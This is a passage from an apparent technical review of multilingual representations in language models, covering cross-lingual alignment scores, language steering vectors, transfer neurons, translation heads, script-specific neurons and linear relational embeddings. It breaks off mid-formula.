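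Research on generative models has produced its own predictors, usually under the name cross-lingual alignment, meaning that a model represents similar meanings similarly whatever the language. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, proposed a score based on the hidden states for translated sentences. If cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in English, the score at a given layer is the share of sentences for which

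cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i.

A sentence and its translation must therefore be closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. In the first table of invented translations, all three French sentences have the same offset from their English partners, so their neighbourhood retention with k = 1 is 1. Bitext mining matches two of the three correctly. MEXA counts only one, because the French question about the station is closer to the English cat sentence than to its own English version.

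Kargaran and colleagues calculated the score from 100 sentences in FLORES, a collection of professionally translated texts, or from 103 Bible verses. They tested nine generative models on multiple-choice questions in up to 116 languages. The average Pearson correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.90. With their default settings, the correlation was 0.93 for FLORES and 0.88 for the Bible. Old spellings and memorised verses may have interfered with the Bible result.

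MEXA, which compares the similarity between translations with their similarity to other sentences, correlated more strongly with benchmark accuracy than the average cosine between translations did. For Gemma 1 7B, the correlations with accuracy on the reading test Belebele were 0.926 for MEXA and 0.765 for the average cosine. For Llama 1 7B, they were 0.837 and 0.647. Languages with high cosines between translations also tended to have high cosines between unrelated sentences, so the raw cosine partly reflected how close together all of a model's vectors were.

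This is better evidence of prediction than the Tatoeba result in one respect, because answering a reading question is not a nearest-neighbour search. But Myntti and colleagues compare models within one language, while Kargaran and colleagues compare languages within one model. A language with a lot of training text will probably be both well aligned and well understood, so the two could correlate without either causing the other. Kargaran and colleagues also acknowledge that a test with about ten well-supported languages would not be very informative, because alignment would be high for all of them, which is the same compression problem across languages.

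Alignment also can't make up for a weak model. Llama 2 was better aligned than OLMo 1.7, another English-centred model, but worse at the English tasks, and the two had similar accuracy in other languages. Kargaran and colleagues estimate actual accuracy by multiplying the alignment score by the model's English accuracy. For questions with four possible answers, the ideal line then runs from 25 percent, the accuracy of guessing, to 100 percent.

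### Which alignment score works best?

*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of calculating alignment in 44 languages, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. For the reading test, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.97 with the best method for each model. A method chosen in advance would generally do somewhat worse, because these are the best of many results for each model. The reading test and the alignment scores also come from texts in the same domain, which the researchers say may inflate the correlations.

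Average neuron-wise correlation was the best method most often, though no method was best everywhere. For each dimension of the vectors, it calculates the correlation between the values for sentences and the values for their translations, then averages the results over all dimensions. Because a constant offset between languages doesn't affect a correlation, this measure is close to r in the idealised translations, the agreement in content between partners, except that it uses the original dimensions instead of ICA components. Its success is slight evidence that agreement in content may also account for most of the ICA measure's predictive power.

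Translation into a language raised a further problem, because standard scores aren't comparable across target languages. The score chrF counts matching strings of characters, and one Chinese character carries more information than one Latin letter. Qwen3's base model averaged 59.4 when translating into English and 19.5 into Chinese, which doesn't mean its Chinese was three times worse. Al Ali and colleagues therefore added a score based on pointwise mutual information,

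PMI = log p(y|x) − log p(y),

where y is the translation and x the source sentence. It measures how much more likely the source makes the translation, averaged over tokens, and cancels some of what is peculiar to the target language.

For five of the six models, the source language's alignment with English predicted translation quality, measured with chrF, better than the direct alignment between the source and target languages did. With PMI, the best weighted combination had between 0 and 12 percent of the weight on direct alignment and the rest on each language's alignment with English. For seven pairs of closely related languages, however, direct alignment had at least 84 percent of the weight. That comparison has only 14 data points, counting both directions, but it suggests that the best predictor can depend on the language pair.

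### Single questions and deliberate changes

Comparing individual questions within one language removes many of the confounds. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and compared those it also got right in another language with those it got wrong there. The questions it got right were better aligned with English in 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and alignment measure, but the difference was significant in only eight. The effect on single questions looks much weaker than a correlation of 0.90 across languages would suggest.

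They also intervened directly on 148 reading questions that the model got right in English but wrong in Italian, copying the English hidden state into the Italian run at one token and one layer. Doing this at the 14th layer corrected 68.9 percent of the answers. Copying from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter also corrected some, but 41.2 percent changed only with the matching question.

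This is causal evidence that something in the English hidden state can correct the Italian answer. But that something may be an answer the model has already partly computed by that point in the English run, rather than alignment in the sense of a shared meaning. Replacing a hidden state with a better one also isn't the same as training a model to have a higher alignment score.

In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R, a multilingual model with 270 million parameters, to give translations similar representations in four language pairs. They used different combinations of sentence-level, word-level and ordinary language-modelling objectives. They then trained the model on tasks in English and tested it in nine other languages.

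They aligned one model on German and English with all three objectives, then froze it and trained only a final classifier. Its accuracy at sorting sentences by topic rose by 13 percentage points, while its accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell by 3. No single alignment score for that model could have predicted both changes. When they trained the whole model on the task instead, most gains and losses were small. The training updates for alignment and for the task were often nearly perpendicular, especially when one concerned sentences and the other concerned words.

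By contrast, *AlignX* (2025) reports that a two-stage method for aligning generative models brought their multilingual representations closer together and improved performance on several benchmarks. The two papers' results may differ because of the models, the tasks or the training, so they don't contradict each other. Together, they show that a higher alignment score is not a reliable sign that a model has improved.

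Similar questions had already come up in work on building bilingual dictionaries from word vectors. Matching words between two languages is easy if their vector spaces are nearly isomorphic, meaning that they have almost the same shape up to a simple mapping. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) added a measure of this similarity to the training objective and got better dictionaries, even when the two languages' training texts came from different domains. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) argues that the languages themselves can't explain all the variation in such results. Mismatches such as Spanish *dedo*, which covers both fingers and toes, are relatively rare.

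The dictionary result is encouraging for geometric measures, and it also shows that they work best on tasks that depend directly on the similarity they measure. Unlike labelling parts of speech, building a dictionary by mapping one space onto another is such a task.

### When to expect a useful prediction

Neighbourhood retention should predict a task's score when models score higher for placing true partners close together, the measured pairs have the relation that the task tests, and the models differ clearly in ability. Tatoeba, ARCChallenge and most of WebFAQ meet these conditions. RTE3 fails the first condition because models score higher on it for placing the measured pairs far apart. SummEval fails the second because it tests a different relation, and English WebFAQ fails the third because most models score about the same on it.

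The peak also requires that one difference dominate in nearly every pair, as language does in Tatoeba, and that the dataset be large enough for a stable fit. A researcher who doesn't know in advance whether a relation has this form should expect results as uneven as those for WebFAQ, and should at least check that the sign of the correlation stays the same when the number of components changes.

Prompts should match those used to produce the official scores. It would also help to compare each measure with a simple baseline, such as a model's size or its average score on other tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues found a strong link between size and performance, so we learn little about geometry from a geometric measure that predicts performance no better than parameter count does.

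Predicting benchmark scores is most useful when the benchmark takes a lot of compute. Myntti and colleagues used about 20 GPU-hours in total for the Tatoeba, ARCChallenge and SummEval scores that they had to calculate themselves, so predicting those would save little compute. WebFAQ took about 1,440 GPU-hours because it has more than 100,000 examples per language. Retention on a sample of 5,000 pairs predicted the full ranking with a correlation of at least 0.86 in 12 of the 13 languages. But the same 5,000 pairs could also serve as a small search benchmark, with no extra embedding. Myntti and colleagues don't report how well that small benchmark would predict the full scores, but its predictions would probably be hard to improve on.

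## Language offsets inside generative models

Researchers can change a language direction in a generative model's hidden states and see whether the language of its text changes. They can't run this test on an embedding model because it produces no text, though they can still measure a language direction in its output.

If a direction separates French hidden states from English ones, the states contain information about language, but later layers may not use it. Adding or removing the direction tests its effect on the output. If adding it makes the model write French, the direction can influence the output. If removing it stops the model from writing French, the model depends on it, unless the removal has damaged the model more generally.

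### Where translations become similar

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, compared English sentences with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian ones at every layer of three 32-layer generative models, including LLaMA3-8B. They represented each sentence by its last token's hidden state. For each layer, they subtracted the average cosine similarity of unrelated sentence pairs from that of translation pairs. The difference was small in the first and last layers and largest in the middle.

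The result fits a common account of multilingual models, in which early layers move text from a language-specific region into a shared, mostly English-centred one, middle layers process the meaning, and the last layers move it back.

The gap reflects shared meaning, but it also depends on the size of the component common to all sentences. Suppose this component makes up a share s of every state's squared length, and the rest has a cosine of r for translations and 0 for unrelated sentences. Translations then have a similarity of s + (1 − s)r and unrelated sentences have s, so the gap is (1 − s)r. If r is 0.8, the gap is 0.08 when s is 0.9 and 0.40 when s is 0.5. The gap can therefore widen in the middle layers just because the common component shrinks.

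Such a component doesn't affect neighbour overlap. With five neighbours, the overlap also peaked in the middle layers, which is better evidence that translations agree more there.

Tezuka and Inoue also trained a logistic regression to tell translation pairs from unrelated pairs, and its accuracy was above 70 percent in most layers. This is weaker evidence because the classifier adds a score for one sentence to a score for the other, so its output can't measure whether the two match. If the unrelated pairs were re-pairings of the same sentences, both classes would have the same average input, and the best-fitting weights would all be zero.

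The languages also don't merge completely. In plots of the first two principal components, Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, while Japanese and Korean remained partly separate even in the middle layers.

A shared region isn't necessarily neutral either. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They rotated the models' representations to match as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell on contrasts such as red versus white. Bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models with different random seeds differed from each other, and on average the difference was largest in the middle layers. English hidden states therefore depend partly on what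 else the model has learned, so they are not a fixed reference point for measuring offsets.

### Switching off the neurons that move the states

In every layer, a feed-forward block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state. Tezuka and Inoue call each weight a neuron, and they looked for "transfer neurons", whose vectors move the hidden state towards a chosen target. In the first 20 layers, the target was the midpoint between the average hidden states for English and the other language. In the last 12, it was the other language's average. Neither target depends on which sentences are translations of each other.

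They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons from the first 20 layers (0.2 percent of all neurons) to zero. This sharply reduced the gap between translations and unrelated sentences, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

They also tested LLaMA3-8B on factual questions, keeping those that the intact model had answered with a word-overlap score (F1) above 0.5:

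| Language | Intact model | Change without transfer neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter for answering questions. Dutch and Italian states start close to English and should need the least moving, yet those two languages lost the most, while Korean, whose states start much further away, lost very little. This suggests that the neurons do more than move states between languages.

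The random neurons are also a weak control, because the method selects neurons that move the state a lot, and most random neurons probably add much smaller vectors. A fairer comparison would zero neurons that make equally large contributions in other directions.

### Steering with a language vector

Generative models sometimes answer in the wrong language, especially when the user writes in one language and asks for an answer in another. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by adding a language vector to the hidden states at every layer.

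The language vectors come from the model's hidden states on the parallel sentences in FLORES. At each layer, averaging the hidden states over all tokens of all sentences in a language L gives a mean m_L. The average of these means over all languages represents the content that the languages share, and subtracting it from m_L leaves the language vector d_L.

Suppose the means are (4, 1) for English, (6, 3) for French and (5, 5) for German. The shared content is (5, 3), so the language vectors are (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (0, 2). To get a German answer to a French question, ReCoVeR adds the German vector minus the French one, rescaled to a chosen length α:

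new h = h + α (d_target − d_source) / |d_target − d_source|.

Here the difference is (−1, 2), which is also the German mean minus the French mean, because the shared content cancels. ReCoVeR's vector for moving between two languages is therefore the difference between their means. Subtracting the shared content matters only when the question and answer are in the same language, because the method then adds d_L alone.

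The parallel corpus is still useful, even though the method never uses the matches between individual sentences. If the French text came from news and the German text from recipes, the difference between their means would include the difference in topic.

Sterz and colleagues tested the method on questions in seven languages other than English, with an instruction to answer in a different language. The table gives the percentage of lines in the requested language and the percentage of correct answers:

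| Model | Right language, before | Right language, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 93.7 | 16.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0 | 88.1 | 27.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 76.1 | 17.9 | 27.4 |

Steering has a very large effect on the language of the output, but its effect on accuracy is harder to interpret because an answer counts as correct only if it is in the requested language. For Llama, the ratio of correct answers to lines in the requested language fell from about a half to about a quarter with steering. Steering may have made some answers worse, or the unsteered model may have used the requested language mainly on easier questions. One of the paper's examples of a steered answer is correct but ungrammatical. On translated multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to pick an option, steering changed Llama's accuracy by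 at most 0.4 percentage points.

When the question and answer were meant to be in the same language, Llama and Qwen already used the right language over 98 percent of the time on one benchmark, and the vectors made little difference.

The most informative test removed the instruction naming the answer language, so that only the steering vector indicated it. For Llama and Gemma, steering alone worked better than the instruction alone. Sterz and colleagues don't report a control with a random vector of the same length. Such a vector might produce nonsense, but it is very unlikely to produce German, so the control is hardly needed. Adding the language vector is therefore enough to change the output language.

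They also removed steering from one layer of Qwen at a time. Performance dropped most for layers 1 and 2, and dropped again for layers 22 to 27. This agrees with the layerwise similarities, which suggest that language matters most near the beginning and end of the model.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, steer hidden states in both directions during a single answer. In the middle layers, they move the states towards English by adding the average difference between hidden states for English solutions and those for solutions to the same problems in another language. In later layers, they add a vector that moves the states back. Across six models and four reasoning benchmarks, accuracy in languages other than English rose by an average of 5.48 percent, and the share of answers in the right language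 rose by 3.78 percent.

This fits the account of English-centred middle layers. But the models solve more problems correctly in English, so the first vector may also contain a difference between good and bad reasoning. Building it only from problems the model solves in both languages would help separate the language difference from the reasoning difference.

### The same offset in document search

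Jang and colleagues found that a standard score for document search can hide an embedding model's bias toward documents in the query's language. For English queries on European Parliament debates, multilingual-e5-large placed 30.2 percent of the relevant documents in its top 20, but only 9.5 percent of those in other languages.

SHIFT, which subtracts the mean language offset from the documents, raised this model's recall of relevant documents in other languages from 0.540 to 0.694 over four benchmarks. The benefit was larger with Chinese queries. On one benchmark, this model's ranking score rose from 0.321 to 0.825, while bge-m3's rose only from 0.824 to 0.831, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

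Jang and colleagues also varied the fraction of the offset they subtracted. Five of the six models did best with the whole offset, as we would expect if languages differed by a constant vector. For multilingual-e5-large, the best fraction was 0.6.

When they increased the fraction for Chinese documents alone, recall of relevant Chinese documents kept rising, but overall recall eventually fell. They interpret the steady rise as a sign that the direction is accurate. Chinese recall could also rise if all the Chinese documents moved up the ranking and pushed out documents in other languages, whether or not the direction improved the match between queries and documents.

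### Shift or rotation?

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested whether languages differ by a rotation as well as a constant offset. They gave eight generative models 1,500 factual claims in eight languages and measured how strongly each model preferred the answer "TRUE" to "FALSE". Their main score, AUROC, measures how well this preference separates true claims from false ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

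The average was 0.870 in English and about 0.82 in the other languages. Llama-3B scored only 0.523 in Arabic, but a linear classifier trained on its hidden states separated true from false Arabic claims with a score of 0.871. The hidden states therefore contained information that hardly affected the model's answer.

Their method, RoSh, replaces the hidden state h at the answer position with

(h − μ_L) R + μ_English,

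where μ_L and μ_English are the two languages' averages. R is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the states but can't stretch them. They choose the R that brings the centred states of 750 claims as close as possible to those of their English partners, and apply the correction at up to three layers.

In their worked example, shown here without a third coordinate that is always zero, the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate:

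| Claim | English | Arabic | After the shift | After shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

The Arabic states separate true from false on the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer. The shift aligns the averages but leaves the separation on that coordinate, and the rotation then moves it to the one that determines the answer. In a real model, a shift can still help because the later layers aren't linear.

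These are the average scores over eight models and seven languages:

| Change to the hidden states | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Shift and rotation fitted to scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

The rotation alone helped more than the shift alone, so a constant offset doesn't fully describe how these hidden states differ between languages. But the average gain is modest, and more than two thirds of it comes from the two smallest models, Llama-3B and Mistral-7B.

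The unconstrained map did worse than no correction. It was trained on 750 pairs in at least 3,072 dimensions, so it fits the training claims closely but distorts new ones. Ahmad and colleagues tried only one weak setting of the penalty that limits such distortion, so a stronger penalty might have produced a better linear map.

The scrambled pairs show that the rotation depends on correct pairing, but they don't test the shift, which is the same for any pairing. Ahmad and colleagues abandoned an earlier method based on a single steering vector because it failed the scrambling control on four of six models. If that vector was a mean difference, scrambling couldn't have changed it, so the failure wasn't evidence against the method.

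A stricter control would pair each true claim with a different true claim of the same kind, such as one claim about shared borders with another. If the resulting rotation worked almost as well, the benefit would come from aligning truth and subject matter in general, not from matching individual claims.

### Separating the target language from the meaning

To translate, a model must write in the right language and preserve the meaning of the source. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for separate signals for these two requirements in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one.

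The original prompts contained five sentences and their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. In one corrupted version, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of other languages, which removed the signal for the target language. In the other, the translations were in the target language but had meanings unrelated to the source sentences. This second version is effectively a shuffled-pair control inside the prompt.

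To test a head, they ran the model on a corrupted prompt but replaced that head's output with its average from intact prompts. If this made the correct next token much more likely, the head carried some of the missing information. Because a sentence has many tokens, they ran the test at the token where the model's predictions for the intact and corrupted prompts differed most.

Across 20 translation directions, fewer than 1 percent of the heads stood out, and they were largely the same for every direction. The top 5 percent of "language heads" and the top 5 percent of "translation heads" had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13, which means about 23 percent of each set also belonged to the other, compared with 5 percent for random sets. The two signals are therefore mostly but not completely separate.

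Lasnier and colleagues then gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence without asking for a translation or naming a language. Adding the average outputs of about 1 percent of the heads from each set produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction. Using only one set worked much worse.

When the model translated from English, removing 1 percent of the language heads made it mix languages, and quality collapsed. When it translated into English, it kept writing English without those heads, but removing the translation heads badly damaged the meaning. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is the model's default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write other languages.

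A vector for equivalent meaning taken from one translation direction usually also worked in another, with Wolof the main exception. These vectors had cosine similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 across directions. The language vectors were similar mainly when the target language was the same, with exceptions such as Japanese and Chinese.

The equivalence vector resembles an instruction to preserve whatever the source means, and doesn't contain the meaning of a particular sentence. It therefore differs from the agreement in content between partners, which neighbourhood retention measures.

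At least part of each language vector seems to encode places and culture. When Lasnier and colleagues checked which tokens these vectors favoured in Gemma-3-4B, they found *Tanzania* and *Kenya* for Swahili, and *Brazilian* and *soccer* for Portuguese.

*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) studies single-word translation in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. A function vector combines the average outputs of the attention heads that matter for a task, and adding it to the hidden state can make the model perform the task without examples. The translation prompts list words with their equivalents in another language.

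Language and meaning are harder to separate in single words, because the first token of *jaune* largely determines both. Using their method, Lasnier and colleagues identified four of the top five heads from an earlier study of English-Chinese word translation as language heads. A function vector from English-French word pairs may therefore combine "write French" with "keep the meaning", and their results suggest that only the second part should carry over to other languages.

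### Script or language?

Hindi and English differ in script as well as vocabulary and grammar, so a direction that separates them may partly encode script. The vectors that Sterz and colleagues built give some support for this. In Llama, the Chinese and Japanese vectors are close together, although the languages are unrelated. In Qwen, however, Chinese is closer to Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which all use different scripts.

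In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by rewriting text in the Latin alphabet while keeping the words and their order. They looked for units (neurons or sparse autoencoder features) active mainly for one language, then compared the units found for the original and romanised versions.

The two sets typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3. The overlap between romanised text and English was also low, near zero. Shuffling the word order had much less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The pattern was similar in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which translated romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text doesn't fully explain the low overlap.

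This is good evidence that script strongly affects which units respond to a language, but it doesn't show that language directions encode only script. ReCoVeR can make a model answer in German or French, and script alone couldn't determine which, because the two languages share an alphabet.

Selecting units with a cutoff can also exaggerate the difference between two directions. Suppose native-script Hindi moves two units by 1.0 and 0.9, and romanised Hindi moves them by 0.9 and 1.0. If we keep only the top unit for each, the sets don't overlap, even though the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

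A more direct test could use Serbian, which is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. If the model encodes the language separately from its script, the offsets from English to the two versions would have a large common part. Using Serbian would also avoid the unfamiliar spellings that automatic romanisation can produce.

Verma and colleagues also intervened on the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment, they replaced the neurons' values in English text with their Hindi averages, and the reverse. In the other, they set neurons to zero. The table gives the resulting perplexity, a measure of prediction error, divided by its original value:

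| Neurons changed | Intervention | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in both native and romanised text | Other language's average | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Found only in native text | Other language's average | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Found in both normal and shuffled text | Set to zero | 1.12 | 2.79 |
| Found only in normal text | Set to zero | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Matched random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06. The 0.31 ratio reflects the model's switch to fluent English, which it predicts more easily, not an improvement in its Hindi.

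English uses the Latin alphabet, so the neurons found only in its "native" text can't reflect a change of script in English. They probably appear because the method evaluates each neuron relative to the other languages, whose script did change. This is another reason not to treat low overlap as a direct measure of how much script matters.

Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on neurons that are unaffected by changes in script or word order. The shuffling results support this, but the romanisation results suggest the opposite, since the neurons specific to native text had by far the larger effects. The two experiments used different interventions, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

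Information that a classifier can read from neurons may have little effect on the model's predictions. Linear classifiers predicted a language's family, grammar and sound system best from the neurons common to both scripts, but replacing these neurons' values with those of another language barely changed the model's predictions.

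## Factual relations and sentence rewrites as linear maps

A constant offset can work for translation if only the language changes, but it can't be exact for most factual relations. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, but a model's hidden states for them, s₁ and s₂, differ because the model can produce different facts about each. If adding one vector v mapped both to the vector for *trumpet*, then s₁ + v would equal s₂ + v, and the two hidden states would be identical. A constant offset can therefore be exact only when no two subjects have the same answer. The relation between country and capital meets this condition, though the offsets in word vectors are weak evidence even for this relation.

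An affine map Ws + b avoids this problem because the matrix W can send different vectors to the same point. W can keep what distinguishes trumpeters from guitarists and discard everything else about them.

### An affine map from the model's own slopes

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside generative models. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state in a middle layer at the last token of the subject, "Miles Davis". Let o be the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o = F(s), where F is a nonlinear function that also depends on the rest of the prompt.

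Close to one subject s₀, a straight-line approximation works for any smooth function:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes as the j-th input number changes. Multiplying out gives Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀), an affine map with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀.

An approximation around Miles Davis may be poor for Cat Stevens, so Hernandez and colleagues average W and b over eight subjects. They call the result a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a method that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed around 2000. Eight examples are enough because each one provides a full matrix of slopes. A linear regression on the same examples uses only eight input-output pairs, and it matched the model less closely.

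The averaged slopes turned out to be too shallow. For four relations, the real change in output between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times the change that W predicted. This can happen when a function is steepest between the sampled points. If an output rises from 0 to 4 as the input goes from 0 to 2, but the slope is 1 at both ends, the end slopes predict a rise of only 2. Hernandez and colleagues correct this by multiplying W by a constant β, which gives

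LRE(s) = βWs + b.

### Faithfulness and the 47 relations

The faithfulness of an LRE is the share of subjects for which its most probable next token matches the model's, whether or not the model is correct. If the model wrongly predicts "guitar" as Miles Davis's instrument, the affine map must also predict "guitar" to count as faithful for that subject.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, keeping only facts that the model answered correctly. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is now very old. Almost half of the relations had a faithfulness above 60 percent. With β at 2.25, average faithfulness was 59 percent, compared with 43 percent without the correction.

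They also tried an offset alone, s + b, where b is the average of o − s over the eight examples. It was much less faithful than the LRE for factual, commonsense and linguistic relations and for social biases. This is a harder test than a word analogy because s and o come from different layers, where the same axes may represent different things. The result shows that an offset can't replace the layers in between, but an offset could still relate two texts' vectors at the same layer.

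The clearest failure was the relation between companies and their CEOs. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6 percent faithfulness. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies generally did worst. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

A second measure, causality, tests whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. To turn "trumpet" into "guitar", the edit adds W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the subject's hidden state, where o′ is the output state for a guitarist and W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse that leaves out the weakest directions of W. Causality is the share of such edits that make the new answer the most probable. It averaged 0.81 and was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, so a map that doesn't reliably predict the model's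 answers can still be used to change them.

### Facts that appear often in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, suspected that relations differ because some facts are more common in the training data. For two OLMo models, whose training data is public, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they used counts over whole documents.

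Across about two dozen factual relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences of subject and object, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone, and 0.59 with that of the object alone. The researchers preferred causality to faithfulness because an early model that gives the same answer to everything is easy to imitate.

Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference when a relation passed the threshold during training. Some relations had passed it by the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion of about 2 trillion tokens.

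Stars and their constellations are an exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but causality was only 44 percent, and a star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average. A model can therefore learn a relation well without having a good linear map for it.

This evidence is correlational, since Merullo and colleagues didn't train models on altered data. Countries and capitals are common in text, but they also differ from stars and constellations in other ways, such as how distinctive their names are. A more direct test would be to train two small models on data that differs only in how often certain facts appear.

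### All models or none

The same relations tend to be linear in separately trained models. The ranking of relations by faithfulness in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2 XL and at 0.71 with the ranking in LLaMA-13B. Frequency might explain why some relations are more linear than others, but it doesn't explain this similarity across models.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect some agreement. A language model makes the probability of token y after text x proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the last layer's hidden state and g(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix M and every g(y) by the inverse of M's transpose leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the new model has different vectors but the same next-token probabilities after every text.

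Now suppose that a relation is affine in the original model, so that for every text s and a fixed question q,

f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a.

Multiplying both sides by M gives

M f(s followed by q) = (MAM⁻¹) M f(s) + Ma.

The relation is also affine in the new model, with the matrix MAM⁻¹ and the constant Ma. The same argument works in reverse, so the relation is affine in both models or in neither.

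Marconato and colleagues prove a more general version that covers models with different numbers of dimensions. This version also requires the relation to lie in the directions of f that affect the output. Parallel differences are guaranteed to stay parallel only within those directions, because another model can distort the other directions in any way, even nonlinearly, and still give the same probabilities.

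The theorem doesn't specify which relations will be linear. It also assumes identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have. And it concerns last-layer hidden states, whereas Hernandez and colleagues start from a middle layer. The theorem makes agreement between similar models less surprising, but it can't fully account for the correlations of 0.85 and 0.71.

### Layer, model and wording

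For the sport a person plays, faithfulness in GPT-J was high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then dropped sharply. When the answer came directly after the name in the prompt, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the late layers replace facts about the subject with information about the next word.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, used a faster method to study layers and wording. They asked a model a question about a sentence, such as what tense it is in, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. They then trained a linear classifier to reproduce these probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence without the question. Training minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Testing every layer took about 40 minutes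 per relation, whereas computing an LRE took about 30 minutes for a single layer.

At the middle layer, the classifier's top answers closely matched the models' own for tense and truth, with F1 scores of at least 0.90 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For identifying which of 20 languages a sentence was in, the score was 0.98 for Llama but only 0.62 for Gemma. Again, a high score doesn't mean the model's answers were correct. Llama was slightly worse at recognising opinions than a rule that always gives the most common answer, yet the classifier reproduced its answers with a score of 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence on the opinion question, so its result is uninformative.

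In Llama, language and tense were easy to read from early layers, while truth and subjectivity were easiest to read in the middle layers. Changing the possible answers from True/False to Yes/No or Valid/Invalid made no difference in Llama, but it changed Gemma's scores considerably, especially in early layers. Asking the question about language in Italian instead of English lowered Llama's score by 6.7 points. For GPT-J, four ways of asking for a capital gave an average faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87.

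The classifier needs less from the model than an LRE does because it only has to choose among a few answers, while an LRE has to pick the right token from the entire vocabulary. The classifier also learns from thousands of sentences. As with other classifiers of hidden states, a high score doesn't show that the model uses what the classifier finds.

### Predicting faithfulness with an entity lens

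Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. To test this, they built an entity lens, which estimates what a model is ready to output about a subject before anyone asks a specific question.

For Canada, the lens uses the prompt "Canada is known for". It takes the Jacobians Jᵢ for eight other countries in the same prompt and computes

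lens(s) = average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

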